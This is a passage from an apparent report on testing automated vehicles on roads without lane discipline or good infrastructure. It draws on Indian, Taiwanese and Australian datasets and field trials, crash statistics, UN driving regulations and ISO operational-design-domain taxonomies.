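Even this list uses lanes, with separate labels for changing lanes on roads with and without lane markings. Where there were no markings, the annotators must have judged for themselves where one lane ended and the next began. The list's "cutting" label, which someone matching labels by name could confuse with a cut-in, refers to a vehicle that interrupts a pedestrian, cyclist or slow vehicle trying to cross the road. The labels would still be useful raw material for Indian test scenarios if the testers replaced the lane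 terms with distances.

Chandra and colleagues report that detectors do much worse on METEOR than on other datasets. One scored 64.8% on Waymo's American data and 12.1% on METEOR, though a newer one fell only from 37.2% to 32.6%. These detectors had been trained on METEOR, so the experiment doesn't test transfer from lane-based roads. Mixed traffic doesn't seem to explain the difficulty either, because all four detectors tested for this scored higher on mixed traffic than on uniform traffic.

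Recognising behaviour was harder still. A program that scored 30% on film clips of people scored 6.1% on METEOR. This comparison also doesn't show how much the lack of lanes matters, because film scenes differ from traffic in many other ways. Researchers can measure lateral clearances directly from drone recordings but not from METEOR, which doesn't provide the paths of surrounding vehicles in fixed coordinates.

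Darshan, Rajesh and Kumari (2026), in *Eyes All Around*, used 360-degree lidar, which should help with motorcycles approaching from the side or behind. They labelled 5,200 frames from Indian cities. On the higher of the two scores reported for each class, their detector reached 92% for cars, 71% for motorcyclists and 67% for pedestrians. Auto-rickshaws appear in the scenes but are not among the six labelled classes. They used the German KITTI dataset to help choose the initial box sizes, but trained and tested the detector only on their own data. The results show that small road users are harder to detect than cars in this traffic, but not whether a detector trained elsewhere would do worse.

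### Lane-following planners among Taiwanese scooters

A more direct test comes from Taiwan, where scooters weave between cars much as motorcycles do in India. *HetroD* (Chen, Chang and colleagues, 2026) uses 17.5 hours of drone footage from six places. About 70% of the 65,400 road users recorded were pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists.

The researchers first tested programs that predict where a road user will be a few seconds later. The score is roughly the distance in metres between the predicted and true end points, with a penalty for low confidence, so lower is better. The table gives results for one of these programs, MTR.

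| Trained on | Recorded from | Error on Waymo | Error on HetroD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waymo (United States) | vehicles | 2.28 | 6.71 |
| SinD (China) | drones | 26.34 | 3.30 |
| HetroD (Taiwan) | drones | 26.49 | 0.44 |

At Taiwanese locations absent from its training data, the locally trained version had an error of 1.17, still far below 6.71. But drone recordings show every road user without interruption, while some road users drop out of view in recordings from a vehicle. Chen and colleagues think the difference in viewpoint explains much of the poor transfer between the two kinds of data. The 6.71 figure therefore doesn't measure the effect of training on lane-based traffic alone.

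Comparing road users within HetroD avoids part of this problem, because the drones filmed them all in the same way. On selected difficult cases, the version trained on Waymo had an error of 3.64 for cars and other large vehicles and 8.69 for two-wheelers, compared with 0.83 and 1.16 for the locally trained version. The gap between the two groups was much larger after training on Waymo. Sideways weaving may explain this, but so may a shortage of two-wheelers in Waymo's data, which would be a fault in the training data rather than in any definition.

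Chen and colleagues also had two rule-based planners drive a simulated vehicle through 4,420 HetroD scenarios. The Intelligent Driver Model adjusts its speed according to the vehicle ahead. PDM-Closed had previously done well on NuPlan, an established planning test.

| Planner | At-fault collisions on NuPlan | At-fault collisions on HetroD | Side contacts with pedestrians or two-wheelers on HetroD |
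| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intelligent Driver Model | 1.6% | 7.4% | 3.1% |
| PDM-Closed | 0.6% | 4.0% | 2.2% |

Side contacts were about four to five times as common as frontal contacts with the same road users. Chen and colleagues also had to switch off the penalty for leaving the road, because the planners rigidly followed the map's centrelines on narrow, busy roads. This is fairly good evidence that the planners' reliance on lanes caused problems.

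However, the collision rates probably overstate the danger. The other road users in the simulation replayed their recorded paths and couldn't react, so a scooter rider who would have made room in real life rode into the car. The researchers had also chosen scenarios with dense or unusual movement. Both planners follow fixed rules, so a system that learned from varied traffic might do better.

### Could lanes remain as a ruler?

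An engineer could object that none of this requires giving up lanes, because a lane marking can serve as a line from which to measure. A motorcycle between two lanes then has a large offset. Agrawal and colleagues did nearly this on Anna Salai, where they fitted a smooth curve to a lane marking and recorded every vehicle's distance along the curve and to the side of it. The method works even if nobody drives in a lane, and on an unmarked road the edge of the carriageway could serve just as well.

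The objection is correct about coordinates, since the positions and speeds in the motorcycle example are the same however many lanes one draws. But testers take their ranges from events that match a definition, as in the Japanese procedure for cut-ins. De Gelder and Op den Camp found 2,992 cut-ins among more than 100,000 vehicles on German motorways by searching for combinations of labels such as "lane change". A similar search with two lanes drawn on the 7 m road would miss the motorcycle, even though its path is recorded to within a few centimetres.

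One way to fix the definition is to count as a cut-in any event in which the projected width of a road user less than a given distance ahead begins to overlap the automated vehicle's. This would cover an ordinary lane change on a motorway as well as the drifting motorcycle, so the same catalogue could be used for both.

The thresholds would still need local measurements. To find cut-ins that mattered, de Gelder and Op den Camp kept only those with a time gap of less than 2 seconds. In Chennai, more than 90% of following two-wheelers and more than three-quarters of following cars were closer than that in steady traffic. By that standard, nearly all the traffic on Anna Salai would count as critical, and testers could not pick out the dangerous cases. An automated car that tried to keep a 2-second gap there would also leave room for motorcycles to cut in repeatedly.

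### Where lanes do and don't hold

The problem extends beyond South Asia, to Taiwan for example, and motorcycles also make up much of the city traffic in Vietnam and Indonesia. In SinD, a set of Chinese recordings, 62% of the road users were pedestrians or on two or three wheels. American data also contain many close encounters between different kinds of road user. On Chen and colleagues' own scale, which runs from 0 to 1, Waymo scores 1.00 for these encounters and HetroD scores 0.89.

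Marked lanes do organise traffic on some South Asian roads. The Mumbai–Pune Expressway, for example, bans motorcycles and auto-rickshaws, the vehicles most able to use the space between lanes. Lane-based scenarios are much more likely to fit this road than a street in central Chennai, though slow trucks and local overtaking habits could still produce values outside the usual ranges. A tester could check the fit by counting how many vehicles straddle a marking for more than a few seconds.

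## Informal road use, and what counts as a violation

Informal road use is regular use of the road that local road users expect but that the written rules or the road's design don't provide for. For example, drivers in Chennai expect a motorcyclist to ride between two marked lanes, although the markings don't provide for it. Informal use is part of a place's road culture, the shared habits and expectations by which road users interpret and respond to one another.

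Much informal road use is habit. In *Shifting Gears*, Martin studies driving as a practice, using interviews and drives in Sweden and the United States. He asks why people can arrive at work and realise they were lost in thought the whole way. Drivers who no longer notice what they do may also find it hard to describe. An engineer who asks local experts about unusual behaviour could therefore hear a lot about rare events but nothing about routine behaviour.

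### Custom, law and bad driving

Melbourne's hook turn is a written rule, although it looks like informal road use to a visitor. Australians drive on the left, so a driver turning right would normally wait in the middle of the road, which in central Melbourne is where the trams run. At junctions with a hook-turn sign, the driver keeps to the left, moves forward to the far side of the junction, waits for the lights on the cross street to turn green, and then turns right across all the lanes. Engineers can find the rule in the traffic regulations and the locations on a map.

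The "Pittsburgh left" is a custom in which a driver waiting to turn left goes first when the lights turn green, while the oncoming driver holds back. Pennsylvania law gives the oncoming driver priority. But many of Pittsburgh's older streets have one lane each way and no separate green light for left turns, so a single waiting car can hold up everyone behind it. The custom clears the queue and delays the oncoming driver by a second or two. No sign shows where it applies, and not every local driver observes it. Pittsburgh has plenty of traffic lights and police, so informal road use isn't limited to poorer countries.

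Illegal driving is informal road use only if people expect it. A drunk driver who enters a motorway in the wrong direction breaks much the same rule as a scooter rider who goes 200 m against the traffic to reach a shop. But where such scooter trips are routine, local drivers look out for them, as they don't for the drunk driver. Poor driving can be common without being a custom. For example, many people forget to indicate, but nobody relies on them to forget. The boundary is blurred because people also get used to bad driving.

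### What riders, passengers and drivers get out of it

In an example with invented distances, a rider on a divided Indian road wants to go back in the direction the traffic is coming from. The nearest gap in the median is 200 m behind her, and the next is 800 m ahead. To reach the gap behind her legally, she has to ride 800 m to the gap ahead, turn, and come back 1,000 m on the other carriageway. Riding against the traffic along the edge of the road would get her there in 200 m, so the road's design makes the legal route nine times as long.

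The German six-layer model can describe a vehicle travelling against its lane's direction, because the model records positions and movements and leaves out norms. The American crash typology would put a crash with that vehicle under vehicles meeting from opposite directions, along with crashes where a car drifts over the centre line. A scenario generator may be unable to produce the case if it assumes that every vehicle travels in its lane's direction. Varying speeds and distances would not expose that false assumption.

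In Nairobi, Accra and Johannesburg, privately run minibuses often stop wherever a passenger waits. This saves the passenger a walk and gets the driver a fare that would otherwise go to the next minibus. A tester using the American list would record "lead vehicle stopped". That entry covers the braking but not the person at the roadside whose raised arm gives local drivers several seconds' warning. A car at 50 km/h travels 42 m in three seconds. The list may well have an entry for the pedestrian, but it also needs a dimension for the relation between the pedestrian and the minibus, as it did for the buffalo calf and its mother.

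Drivers also use the horn and headlights to announce themselves. Many Indian lorries have "Horn please" painted on the back, a request for overtaking drivers to hoot, which helps when the lorry driver has a poor view behind. A taxonomy that describes road users only by type, position and speed gives the same description to an overtaking car that hoots and one that doesn't.

A taxonomy would have to record what a signal means in each region as well as the signal itself. In Britain, drivers often flash their headlights to mean "after you", although the Highway Code tells them to flash only to show that they are there. In India, a flash often means "I'm coming through", which is closer to the Highway Code's rule. A system that had learned to read a flash as "after you" might pull out in front of an Indian lorry whose driver was not giving way.

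### Braking for a rider on the wrong side

An automated car is travelling at 40 km/h in an Indian city. A scooter 60 m ahead is coming towards it at 20 km/h, close to the kerb, so they will meet in 3.6 seconds.

Where riding on the wrong side is a rare violation, testers would reasonably treat a wrong-side rider as an emergency. The car passes if it brakes hard and avoids a collision. It stops in about 8 m at 0.774 g, the deceleration in UN Regulation 157's first driver model.

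But in Chennai the median time gap for a two-wheeler following another vehicle was 0.49 seconds, which is 5.4 m at this speed. If a motorcyclist that close behind takes 1.15 seconds to begin braking, as the model driver does, and then brakes as hard as the car, the motorcycle will hit the back of the car at a relative speed of about 31 km/h. This is a pessimistic case, because many riders look past the vehicle ahead and would react sooner. Even so, the braking that passes the test makes a crash behind the car more likely, and the scooter might have gone by without contact if the car hadn't braked.

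A careful local driver would probably slow down, move half a metre away from the kerb if there was room, and carry on. Where wrong-side riding is routine, a test should therefore measure how closely and how fast the car passes, and fail a car that stops suddenly without good reason. The emergency test is still needed for a rider who swerves into the car's path or a lorry driving the wrong way at 80 km/h.

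The taxonomy is wrong only if it lists wrong-side travel as far rarer than it is in the region, or if it puts a wrong-side scooter at the kerb and a wrong-side lorry in the middle of the road under one entry. Otherwise, the testers have chosen the wrong pass criterion.

### Wrong-side driving in Indian crash statistics

India's road ministry told parliament (Rajya Sabha, 2023) that police had attributed 22,586 of 461,312 crashes in 2022, or 4.9%, to "driving on wrong side/lane indiscipline". Oneindia reports 9,432 deaths under the same combined heading in 2023, 5.5% of all road deaths. Rediff (2025) gives the same 5.5% as deaths from driving on the wrong side, without mentioning lane indiscipline, so readers could easily think the figure covers a narrower category than it does. Vikaspedia's *Road accidents in India* puts the 2019 share of deaths at 6.1%.

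Another difficulty is that each crash in the 2022 figures appears under just one of six causes, since the causes add up exactly to the national total. If a speeding car hits a scooter on the wrong side of the road, the police have to choose between speeding and wrong-side driving. Speeding accounts for 72% of the total, and another 83,744 crashes (18%) are under "others".

The number of head-on collisions suggests that some wrong-side travel may be recorded under other causes. Police counted 84,429 head-on collisions in 2024, or 17.3% of all crashes, according to the Ministry of Road Transport and Highways' *Road Accidents in India 2024*. The count was almost the same in 2023, and both figures are nearly four times the number of crashes attributed to wrong-side driving and lane indiscipline in 2022. Many head-on crashes presumably happen when someone overtakes on an undivided road, which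 needs a different test from riding along the kerb to a gap in the median.

Even perfect records wouldn't show how common the practice is, because the number of crashes depends on both exposure and risk. If f is the share of all distance travelled on the wrong side and r is the crash risk per kilometre there, relative to ordinary travel, then

share of crashes = fr / (fr + 1 − f)

Very different amounts of wrong-side travel could therefore produce 5% of crashes:

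| Risk per kilometre on the wrong side | Share of travel on the wrong side |
| --- | --- |
| half the ordinary risk | 9.5% |
| the same as the ordinary risk | 5.0% |
| ten times the ordinary risk | 0.5% |

Ten times the risk sounds plausible for riders who meet traffic head-on. Riders who go slowly along the edge for a short distance, where everyone expects them, might be fairly safe, so half the risk could also be right, though it sounds strange. The crash figures aren't enough to determine which estimate is correct.

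Even at the lowest share, an automated car could routinely meet wrong-side riders. On a carriageway with 4,000 vehicles an hour, 0.5% is 20 riders an hour. At 20 km/h, they would be 1 km apart on average, and a car coming towards them at 40 km/h would meet about three in every 2 km. Real riders would cluster near median gaps and shops, so a tester would do better to count them with a roadside camera. The ministry is developing a system for police to record the location of each crash on a phone or tablet. Those records could show whether wrong-side crashes also cluster near median gaps and shops.

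### Crossing on red in Strasbourg and Nagoya

Pedestrians offer a cleaner comparison because observers can count both the people who obey a signal and those who don't. Marie Pelé and colleagues watched people at crossings with pedestrian lights in Strasbourg and Nagoya for their 2017 paper, *Cultural influence of social information use in pedestrian road-crossing behaviours*. About 42% of the pedestrians in Strasbourg crossed on red, compared with about 2% in Nagoya.

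France and Japan are both rich countries with well-marked crossings, so poverty and missing infrastructure don't explain the difference. But a few crossings in one city can't represent a country. Road width, traffic volume and the length of the red phase all affect whether people wait, and the figures alone don't separate their effects from that of culture.

A taxonomy can use the same entry, "pedestrian crosses on red", for Nagoya and Strasbourg, but the cities differ in how often a test should include it and how an automated car should respond to a waiting pedestrian. People in Nagoya nearly always wait, so a car that slowed for every person at the kerb would hold up traffic there for little benefit. A car that kept its speed would be much more dangerous in Strasbourg than in Nagoya.

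Dashcam videos that drivers post online could extend such comparisons to many more countries at low cost. They would be better for measuring how fast people cross, or how large a gap in traffic they accept, than for counting violations, because a camera facing along the road often doesn't capture the pedestrian signal. Drivers also choose what to post, and if they prefer near-misses to quiet journeys, the videos will make every country look worse than it is, some more than others.

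### "Reasonably foreseeable" in the UN rules

UN Regulation 157, as reproduced by Lexploria, forbids an active lane-keeping system from causing collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". A collision can be foreseeable whether or not the other road user obeyed the law. India's government publishes wrong-side crash figures every year, so a manufacturer could hardly claim that a rider on the wrong side of the road there was unforeseeable. It could make that claim more plausibly about a wrong-side rider on a German motorway.

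In June 2026, the UN's vehicle standards forum went beyond lane keeping and adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports. These are Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185. Regulation No. 185 was not yet in force in early October 2026. Under a United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July, it counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the countries in the underlying agreement object within six months.

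The new rules are also qualitative. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that the draft global regulation said an ADS "shall not cause a collision" and required it to respond to whatever is relevant to its driving, but set no numerical performance limits. *The UN GTR for ADS*, by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, describes the standard as at least the safety of a competent human driver within the system's ODD, and still uses the words "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". It remains open whether competence is judged by the driving norms of a particular place, such as Pittsburgh or Chennai.

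Someone therefore has to decide what is foreseeable on a given road. Balcombe (2020), in *Certification of AVs*, proposed several sources for foreseeable scenarios, including crash data, risk assessment, developers' experience and systematic variation of test parameters. He also noted that scenarios differ between territories, and suggested that manufacturers might first build their own databases, which could be merged later. Crash data are the most likely of these sources to miss a practice that is common but fairly safe, such as the Pittsburgh left.

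Much of the decision will fall to manufacturers. In a UN meeting record included in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026), Japan's representative explained that the new regulations rely less on strict pass-or-fail tests and more on the manufacturer's safety management, monitoring after launch, and a safety case, which is the manufacturer's documented argument that the system is safe. Manufacturers can therefore include minibuses and wrong-side riders without waiting for anyone to amend a list, but if neither the manufacturer nor the assessor knows the local roads, an omission could go unnoticed until monitoring picks it up.

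The draft of Regulation 185 also has a provision against unreasonable disruption of traffic, which is relevant to the car that stops for every scooter. In April 2026 the United Kingdom proposed clearer guidance on the provision, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026). Under the proposal, normal interactions would be acceptable even if other drivers had to adjust their speed, for example when an automated vehicle joins from a slip road. The proposal's examples come from formal traffic, and it doesn't address streets where riders come the wrong way every minute. It would be reasonable to argue that repeated emergency stops on such a street violate the provision.

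### Follow local custom or the written law?

Written law is a practical standard for tests because anyone can look it up and an authority can check compliance with it. A draft form from the European Commission (2021), like the approval form for Regulation 157, had a line for assessment against local traffic rules. A similar line for local customs would be difficult to fill in, because customs have no official text and may change from one district to the next.

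Local people may also disagree about a custom. In *Lane Violations* (Lok Sabha, 2023), members of India's lower house asked whether the government knew of "blatant violation of lane driving" and why it was reluctant to enforce the rules strictly. The Motor Vehicles (Amendment) Act of 2019 had already raised penalties for traffic offences substantially. A test that required automated cars to drive as other people do would reward the driving that these politicians want to stop. It could also entrench wrong-side riding, which would be safer and more attractive if thousands of cars always made way for it.

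The case for adaptation is that traffic rules work only if people can predict one another. An automated car that moves off the instant the light turns green in Pittsburgh is acting legally, but the driver turning left in front of it may have expected it to wait. If the two collided, a human in the automated car's place could say that the other driver should have yielded, but a human who had lived there for a year would have waited.

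These positions conflict less than they seem to, because a car can respond to a custom without taking part in it. It can legally wait two seconds for someone making a Pittsburgh left, or slow for a scooter on the wrong side, but it would break the law by making the Pittsburgh left itself. Tests can therefore require an ADS to anticipate what local road users regularly do and still drive legally. This is also the more natural reading of "reasonably foreseeable", which refers to what the system should expect of others, not what it may do itself.

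Some cases are harder to classify. If a minibus waits for passengers beside a solid centre line, a car behind it can wait for several minutes or cross the line as everyone else does. Requiring the car to wait could block the street, but allowing it to cross would let a manufacturer decide which laws matter. Legislators are better placed to write an exception, such as permitting cars to cross at low speed when the road ahead is clear. Sounding the horn before overtaking a lorry, by contrast, may be both lawful and expected, and an automated car that stays quiet, as it would in Munich, could surprise a driver who relies on hearing the horn.

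## Infrastructure: unsealed roads, missing markings and local designs

Riding on the wrong side can become a habit when the nearest gap in the median is far away, so road design affects how people use a road. An automated vehicle may depend even more directly on how the road is built. It can use edge and lane lines to find its position, signs and signals to determine what the law requires, and a firm, smooth surface to stop where planned. Its software may also be designed around familiar kinds of vehicles.

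In the ABC News (2017) report that made Volvo's trouble with kangaroos famous, Rita Excell, executive director of the Australian Driverless Vehicle Initiative, said the challenges also included unsealed roads, unmarked highways and road trains (trucks that tow several trailers).

When a road feature is missing, the software can switch itself off, rely on something else, or mistake another object for the missing feature. A mistake is usually the worst outcome, because nothing warns the driver or the rest of the system.

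### How much of Australia's road network is unsealed?

Australia had 899,534 km of unsealed road and 475,612 km of paved road in 2024, according to the federal transport research bureau's *Australian Infrastructure and Transport Statistics Yearbook 2025* (BITRE, 2025), so about 65% of the network is unsealed. Freeways, where much automated driving began, make up 0.4%.

The 65% figure is uncertain because the bureau estimated road lengths from digital maps, which may include tracks that road agencies don't count. The bureau gives a total of about 321,000 km for New South Wales, but Transport for NSW's *AiRAP Automation for Australian Road Safety* gives almost 185,000 km. If the smaller total and the bureau's paved length are both right, a third of the state's roads are unsealed, not 62%. The share of driving on unsealed roads is surely lower, since most of them carry little traffic.

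Taxonomies usually have a value for an unsealed surface, such as "gravel" or "loose". The gap is more likely to be in the test catalogue, which might include gravel only at low speed and high speed only on asphalt with clear edge lines. The combination of gravel and high speed matters because the car takes longer to stop. If loose gravel halves the deceleration, a car at 100 km/h needs about 102 m to stop instead of 51 m. There may also be no edge line to follow, and dust from a truck ahead may hide the verge.

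The training data may be at fault as well. A network trained on Cityscapes, for example, might label a dirt road as "terrain".

### Drifting across lines in Western Australia

Automated steering usually relies on cameras that detect painted lines and roadside features such as kerbs and shoulders, according to *Implications of Pavement Markings for Machine Vision* (2020) from Austroads, the association of Australian and New Zealand road agencies. A small field trial measured how automated steering performs without the lines.

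*Automated Vehicles and the Readiness of Western Australian roads* (Mackenzie, Dutschke and colleagues, 2018) describes tests of two cars with lane departure warning on rural roads south-east of Perth. The driver held the car in the centre of the lane and then let it drift to one side. One camera filmed the wheel and another the dashboard, to show whether the car gave a warning as it crossed the line or edge.

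| What the car crossed | Crossings | Correct warnings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Marked centreline | 99 | 95% |
| Marked edge line | 49 | 90% |
| Unmarked road edge | 41 | 39% |

The overall figure of 81% means little, because the team added some sites where they expected failures. At the five sites they had planned in advance, all on one highway, the cars warned correctly in 106 of 110 crossings. The missing line wasn't the only cause of the 25 failures at unmarked edges, since in 13 of them the car was travelling below the minimum speed its manufacturer recommended. All the tests took place in daylight.

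Five of the 16 correct warnings at unmarked edges came from strips of darker bitumen, 200 to 300 mm wide, that repair crews had left along the road. Both cars treated the strips as lines every time. Without those five crossings, the success rate at unmarked edges falls to 31%. Mackenzie and colleagues thought the strips were harmless at that site. But where a strip runs straight on through a bend, a car that steers itself might follow it off the road.

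The manufacturers' manuals listed both unmarked edges and false lines as limitations, so the failures don't show that anyone lacked a name for an unmarked road. The bitumen strips are a better candidate for a gap in a taxonomy. A tester could correctly describe both a clean road and a road with bitumen strips as "no lane marking", although only the second can mislead the car. To tell them apart, the taxonomy would need a dimension for marks that resemble lines.

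Australia's main highways present fewer difficulties. Austroads' *Infrastructure Changes to Support Automated Vehicles on Rural and Metropolitan Highways* (2019) reports an audit of 25,000 km of road in Australia and New Zealand, including more than 8 million line segments and 8,000 signs. Most freeways and highways could support driver assistance, but significant proportions of the network had no edge lines. The audit covered less than 2% of all roads and concentrated on those most likely to have good markings.

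### Signs and signals along 1,200 km of Queensland roads

Cosmos' *The road ahead for driverless cars* describes a project by the Queensland University of Technology and the state's transport department in which a person drove an instrumented car 1,200 km by day and night. Researchers then ran adapted open-source software on the recordings. iMOVE Australia's *Road Infrastructure Readiness Study* (2020) gives the camera-only results for signs.

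| Road type | Signs correctly identified | Wrong detections, relative to the number of signs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Motorway | 20% | 165% |
| Rural | 35% | 175% |
| Arterial | 45% | 120% |
| Collector (linking local streets to arterials) | 40% | 120% |

The wrong detections can exceed 100% because the software also mistook other roadside objects for signs. At night it correctly identified half as many signs as by day. It found lane lines more reliably, detecting 85% of them on highways and 70% on arterials, though the team left out the sharper bends.

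Unfamiliar Australian designs explain only some of the trouble with signs. Highway Engineering Australia (2020) reports that some signs, lines and lights looked different, and that training on them helped, but not enough for safe autonomous driving. The software also made a large difference, so a developer who tested only a weak program might wrongly blame the signs. In a separate comparison that iMOVE Australia summarises, one program found 49% of the speed signs on a set of roads, while a commercial product from Mobileye found 99% on a smaller sample.

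The software identified 96% of signs correctly when the Queensland team gave it a map that already contained them. That test used only 255 signs, and it partly measured whether the camera could confirm information the software already had. With a map, the software detected about 98% of traffic lights, compared with about 68% on arterial roads without one, but it didn't try to tell red from green.

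Cars can also have trouble reading electronic speed signs. The toll-road company Transurban drove seven commercial cars 5,500 km on motorways in the same state, and the cars misread or failed to read these signs 65% of the time on open roads and 95% of the time in tunnels. The lamps in these signs flash too fast for a person to notice. At 100 flashes a second, each cycle lasts 10 milliseconds, so a camera with a 2-millisecond exposure can take its picture while the lamps are off. Austroads' *Recommended changes to physical infrastructure practices to improve connected and automated vehicle support* reports broad industry backing for a minimum of 200 flashes a second. A camera can't always read a sign that a person can, and a simulator that draws every sign as steadily lit would not reproduce this problem.

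### Overtaking a road train

Excell said that a car passing a road train "needs to understand what that is". The National Heavy Vehicle Regulator (NHVR) allows road trains up to 53.5 m long, according to NHVR's *Length*, which includes changes to the law from August 2026. The limit is 19 or 20 m for most other combinations and 25 m for a B-double, which has two linked semitrailers. Western Australia and the Northern Territory issue their own permits, according to NHVR's *Do I need a road train permit?*, so a tester there would have to check the local limits.

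Suppose an automated car 4.5 m long, travelling at 110 km/h, overtakes a truck doing 90 km/h. The car pulls out 25 m behind the truck and pulls back in 25 m ahead of it.

| Truck length | Time to overtake | Distance the car travels | Clear road needed if another car approaches at 110 km/h |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 m | 13.4 s | 410 m | 820 m |
| 53.5 m | 19.4 s | 594 m | 1,190 m |

A camera behind a road train shows only the back of the last trailer. If the software assumes a length of 20 m, the overtaking car will still be beside the road train when it is due to pull in, and it will need another 6 seconds on the wrong side of the road. Its side sensors should stop it from steering into the trailers, but it could still hit an oncoming car.

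If the taxonomy caps truck length at 25 m, the range is wrong and needs a higher maximum. If it sets no upper limit, only the catalogue needs a longer truck. Trailers can sway on rough roads, so a tester might also need to vary how far the last trailer moves sideways.

### Potholes and speed humps in Indian cities

Missing markings are common in Indian cities as well. *Evaluating Computer Vision Techniques for Urban Mobility on Large-Scale, Unconstrained Roads* (Rithish, Modhugu and colleagues, 2021) used software to assess more than 2,000 km of road filmed across one city. Lane markings were absent or faded on 60.3% of the road, especially on side streets. The software classified 37.5% of the signs as rusted or faded and detected potholes on 4.0% of stretches.

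The pothole figure is rough, because the detector was worse at potholes than at anything else in the study. On test images, only 66% of the potholes it reported were real, and it found 53% of the real ones. For every 100 potholes it reported, there would therefore be about 66/0.53, or 125, real ones. Dense traffic hid many potholes, and around midday the software mistook shadows for them. (A later step removed some of those false reports.)

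Taxonomies rarely omit potholes, but a range based on repair targets, like the Japanese one, can be too narrow for a city that repairs its roads less often.

Rithish and colleagues didn't measure speed humps, so their survey can't show how many Indian humps lack paint. Geometry helps explain why the detector trained on DriveIndia did badly on unmarked humps. A car slowing from 50 to 15 km/h at a comfortable 3 m/s² must start braking about 29 m before the hump. From a camera 1.3 m high, the top of a 10 cm hump 30 m away appears in line with flat road 32.5 m away, so without painted stripes or a shadow, the hump looks almost the same as the road behind it.

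A taxonomy that lists only "speed hump" doesn't distinguish painted humps from unpainted ones, although a car may slow for a painted hump and hit an unpainted one at full speed. It should have a separate dimension for whether local drivers can see an obstacle in time, because this also applies to potholes and kerbs. Drivers who can't see a hump may still notice the car in front brake or bounce.

### Traffic lights in Chandigarh and New Delhi

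For *An Indian Roads Dataset for Supported and Suspended Traffic Lights Detection*, Gautam and Kumar (2022) filmed 10 km routes in Chandigarh and New Delhi with a phone mounted in a car. They call the signals in Chandigarh "supported" and those in New Delhi "suspended", presumably meaning on posts and hanging over the road. The dataset has 3,050 images and about 8,500 labels.

The height of a traffic signal can affect when it leaves a camera's view. If a camera 1.3 m above the road covers up to 20° above the horizontal, a signal hung 5.5 m above the road leaves its view when the car is 11.5 m away. A signal on a 3 m post stays in view until the car is less than 5 m away. A car that stops close to a hanging signal might therefore fail to detect the change to green, or have to rely on a second camera.

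Gautam and Kumar report 97.23% test accuracy, but they didn't train on one city and test on the other, so this doesn't measure the effect of mounting. The score would also be too high if neighbouring video frames, which are nearly identical, were split between the training and test sets. Until someone tests across cities, the different mountings are a reason to collect local images, but only a possible reason to change a taxonomy.

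### Paint the road or improve the vehicle?

Better road markings appear to be good value on average. Austroads' *Road marking practice to support new and future vehicles* (2020) puts the safety benefits at 3.28 times the cost. Better markings help human drivers as well as cars and trucks already on sale. Excell said in ARRB's *ABC talks driverless trucks with ADVI* that trucks already had life-saving technology that couldn't operate on deficient regional roads.

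In 2019, road agencies told Austroads that they hadn't updated their standards mainly because they lacked clear guidance, and that cost was a secondary reason.

An average benefit-cost ratio of 3.28 doesn't justify painting lines on every road. If a kilometre of line costs the same everywhere and its benefit rises in proportion to traffic, painting a road with less than about 30% of the average traffic would cost more than it returned. Many remote roads are probably in that group. Paint is also no use on gravel, so even the edge lines and centrelines that Mackenzie and colleagues wanted on every sealed road would leave unsealed roads unmarked.

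The alternative is to require vehicles to handle roads as they are. iMOVE Australia concludes that vehicles with lidar and detailed maps may need only minimal changes to the physical road, whereas vehicles without them would need harmonised signs, better lighting and more lines. Relying on maps shifts some of the burden to whoever has to keep them up to date. The maps in Transurban's trial sometimes had the wrong speed limit even on motorways, and a flood can shift the edge of a dirt road overnight. Camera-based positioning also worked less well at night and in rural areas, where there were fewer distinctive landmarks.

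Research on such roads is still at an early stage. In September 2025, QUT launched a centre for automated vehicles in rural and remote regions, with 20 researchers from five universities (QUT, 2025). Its co-director Ronald Schroeter said most research had focused on urban robotaxis, which don't face the challenges of a dirt road in outback Queensland. The launch announcement doesn't include an estimate of the cost of making vehicles handle these roads, so there is no cost figure to compare with the 3.28.

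Painting lines is worthwhile on busy sealed roads, but vehicles should still be required to drive without them, because lines fade, dust covers them, and roadworks remove them. Even if a manufacturer excludes unsealed roads from its ODD, the vehicle needs to detect where the asphalt ends. A tester could check this by driving the vehicle towards the end of the asphalt at 100 km/h, with and without an edge line, and measuring how far before that point it begins to slow down.

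## Extending the list, limiting the area of operation, or relying on general learning

A manufacturer whose test list doesn't fit certain roads, such as unsealed ones, can exclude them from its ODD. It can also extend the list, build a test catalogue from local traffic, or argue that its software has learned to drive well enough in general to cope with unfamiliar roads. Most developers will probably combine these responses.

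### Adding a buffalo to the international standard

Extending the list takes little effort, and the published version of ISO 34503 already allows it. If the listed attributes don't adequately describe a place, manufacturers, regulators, local authorities and other stakeholders can add their own. Each addition must be consistent with the existing attributes, sit at the right level and in the right group, and come with a justification and an objective way to measure it.

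A tester in Gujarat who wants to add buffalo would therefore put them among the dynamic elements, under animals if the list has that entry. The tester could justify the addition with a count of encounters on local roads, and could measure the number of buffalo within 20 m of the carriageway. In a computer-readable ODD, the addition can take one line. ASAM, an association that sets data formats for vehicle development and testing, proposed a command for it in the concept paper for its OpenODD language. The tester would write "ADDCOND buffalo TO animal", and the software would then treat buffalo as a kind of animal.

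Clause 12.5 of the ISO standard covers extensibility and the relationships between attributes. These relationships matter because a regional hazard often changes the safe speed. In an example from another clause of the standard, a system may drive at 70 km/h in dry weather but only 40 km/h in rain. An Australian version could allow 100 km/h on an unfenced road by day and 60 km/h at dusk, when kangaroos are about.

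Annex B contains sample ODD definitions for various regions. It is informative, ISO's term for material that sets no requirements. The samples in the 2022 draft were for Canada and the United States, so a council in Gujarat could use them to learn how to write a definition but would have to work out the local content itself.

Lists do grow in practice. The draft defined vulnerable road users as unprotected people such as motorcyclists, cyclists and pedestrians, and the version published a year later also names horse riders. In Britain, BSI's *PAS 1883:2025 Operational design domain (ODD)* (2025) adds attributes for types of motor vehicle and for vulnerable road users. Auto-rickshaws and road trains are types of motor vehicle, so testers have an obvious place to put them.

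### Who notices, and what an extra entry leaves broken

According to ASAM, BSI already acknowledged in its original specification that a list of ODD attributes can never be exhaustive. An extension clause lets teams add missing attributes, but they have to know what to add. For example, a team in Stuttgart that has never thought about buffalo won't add them.

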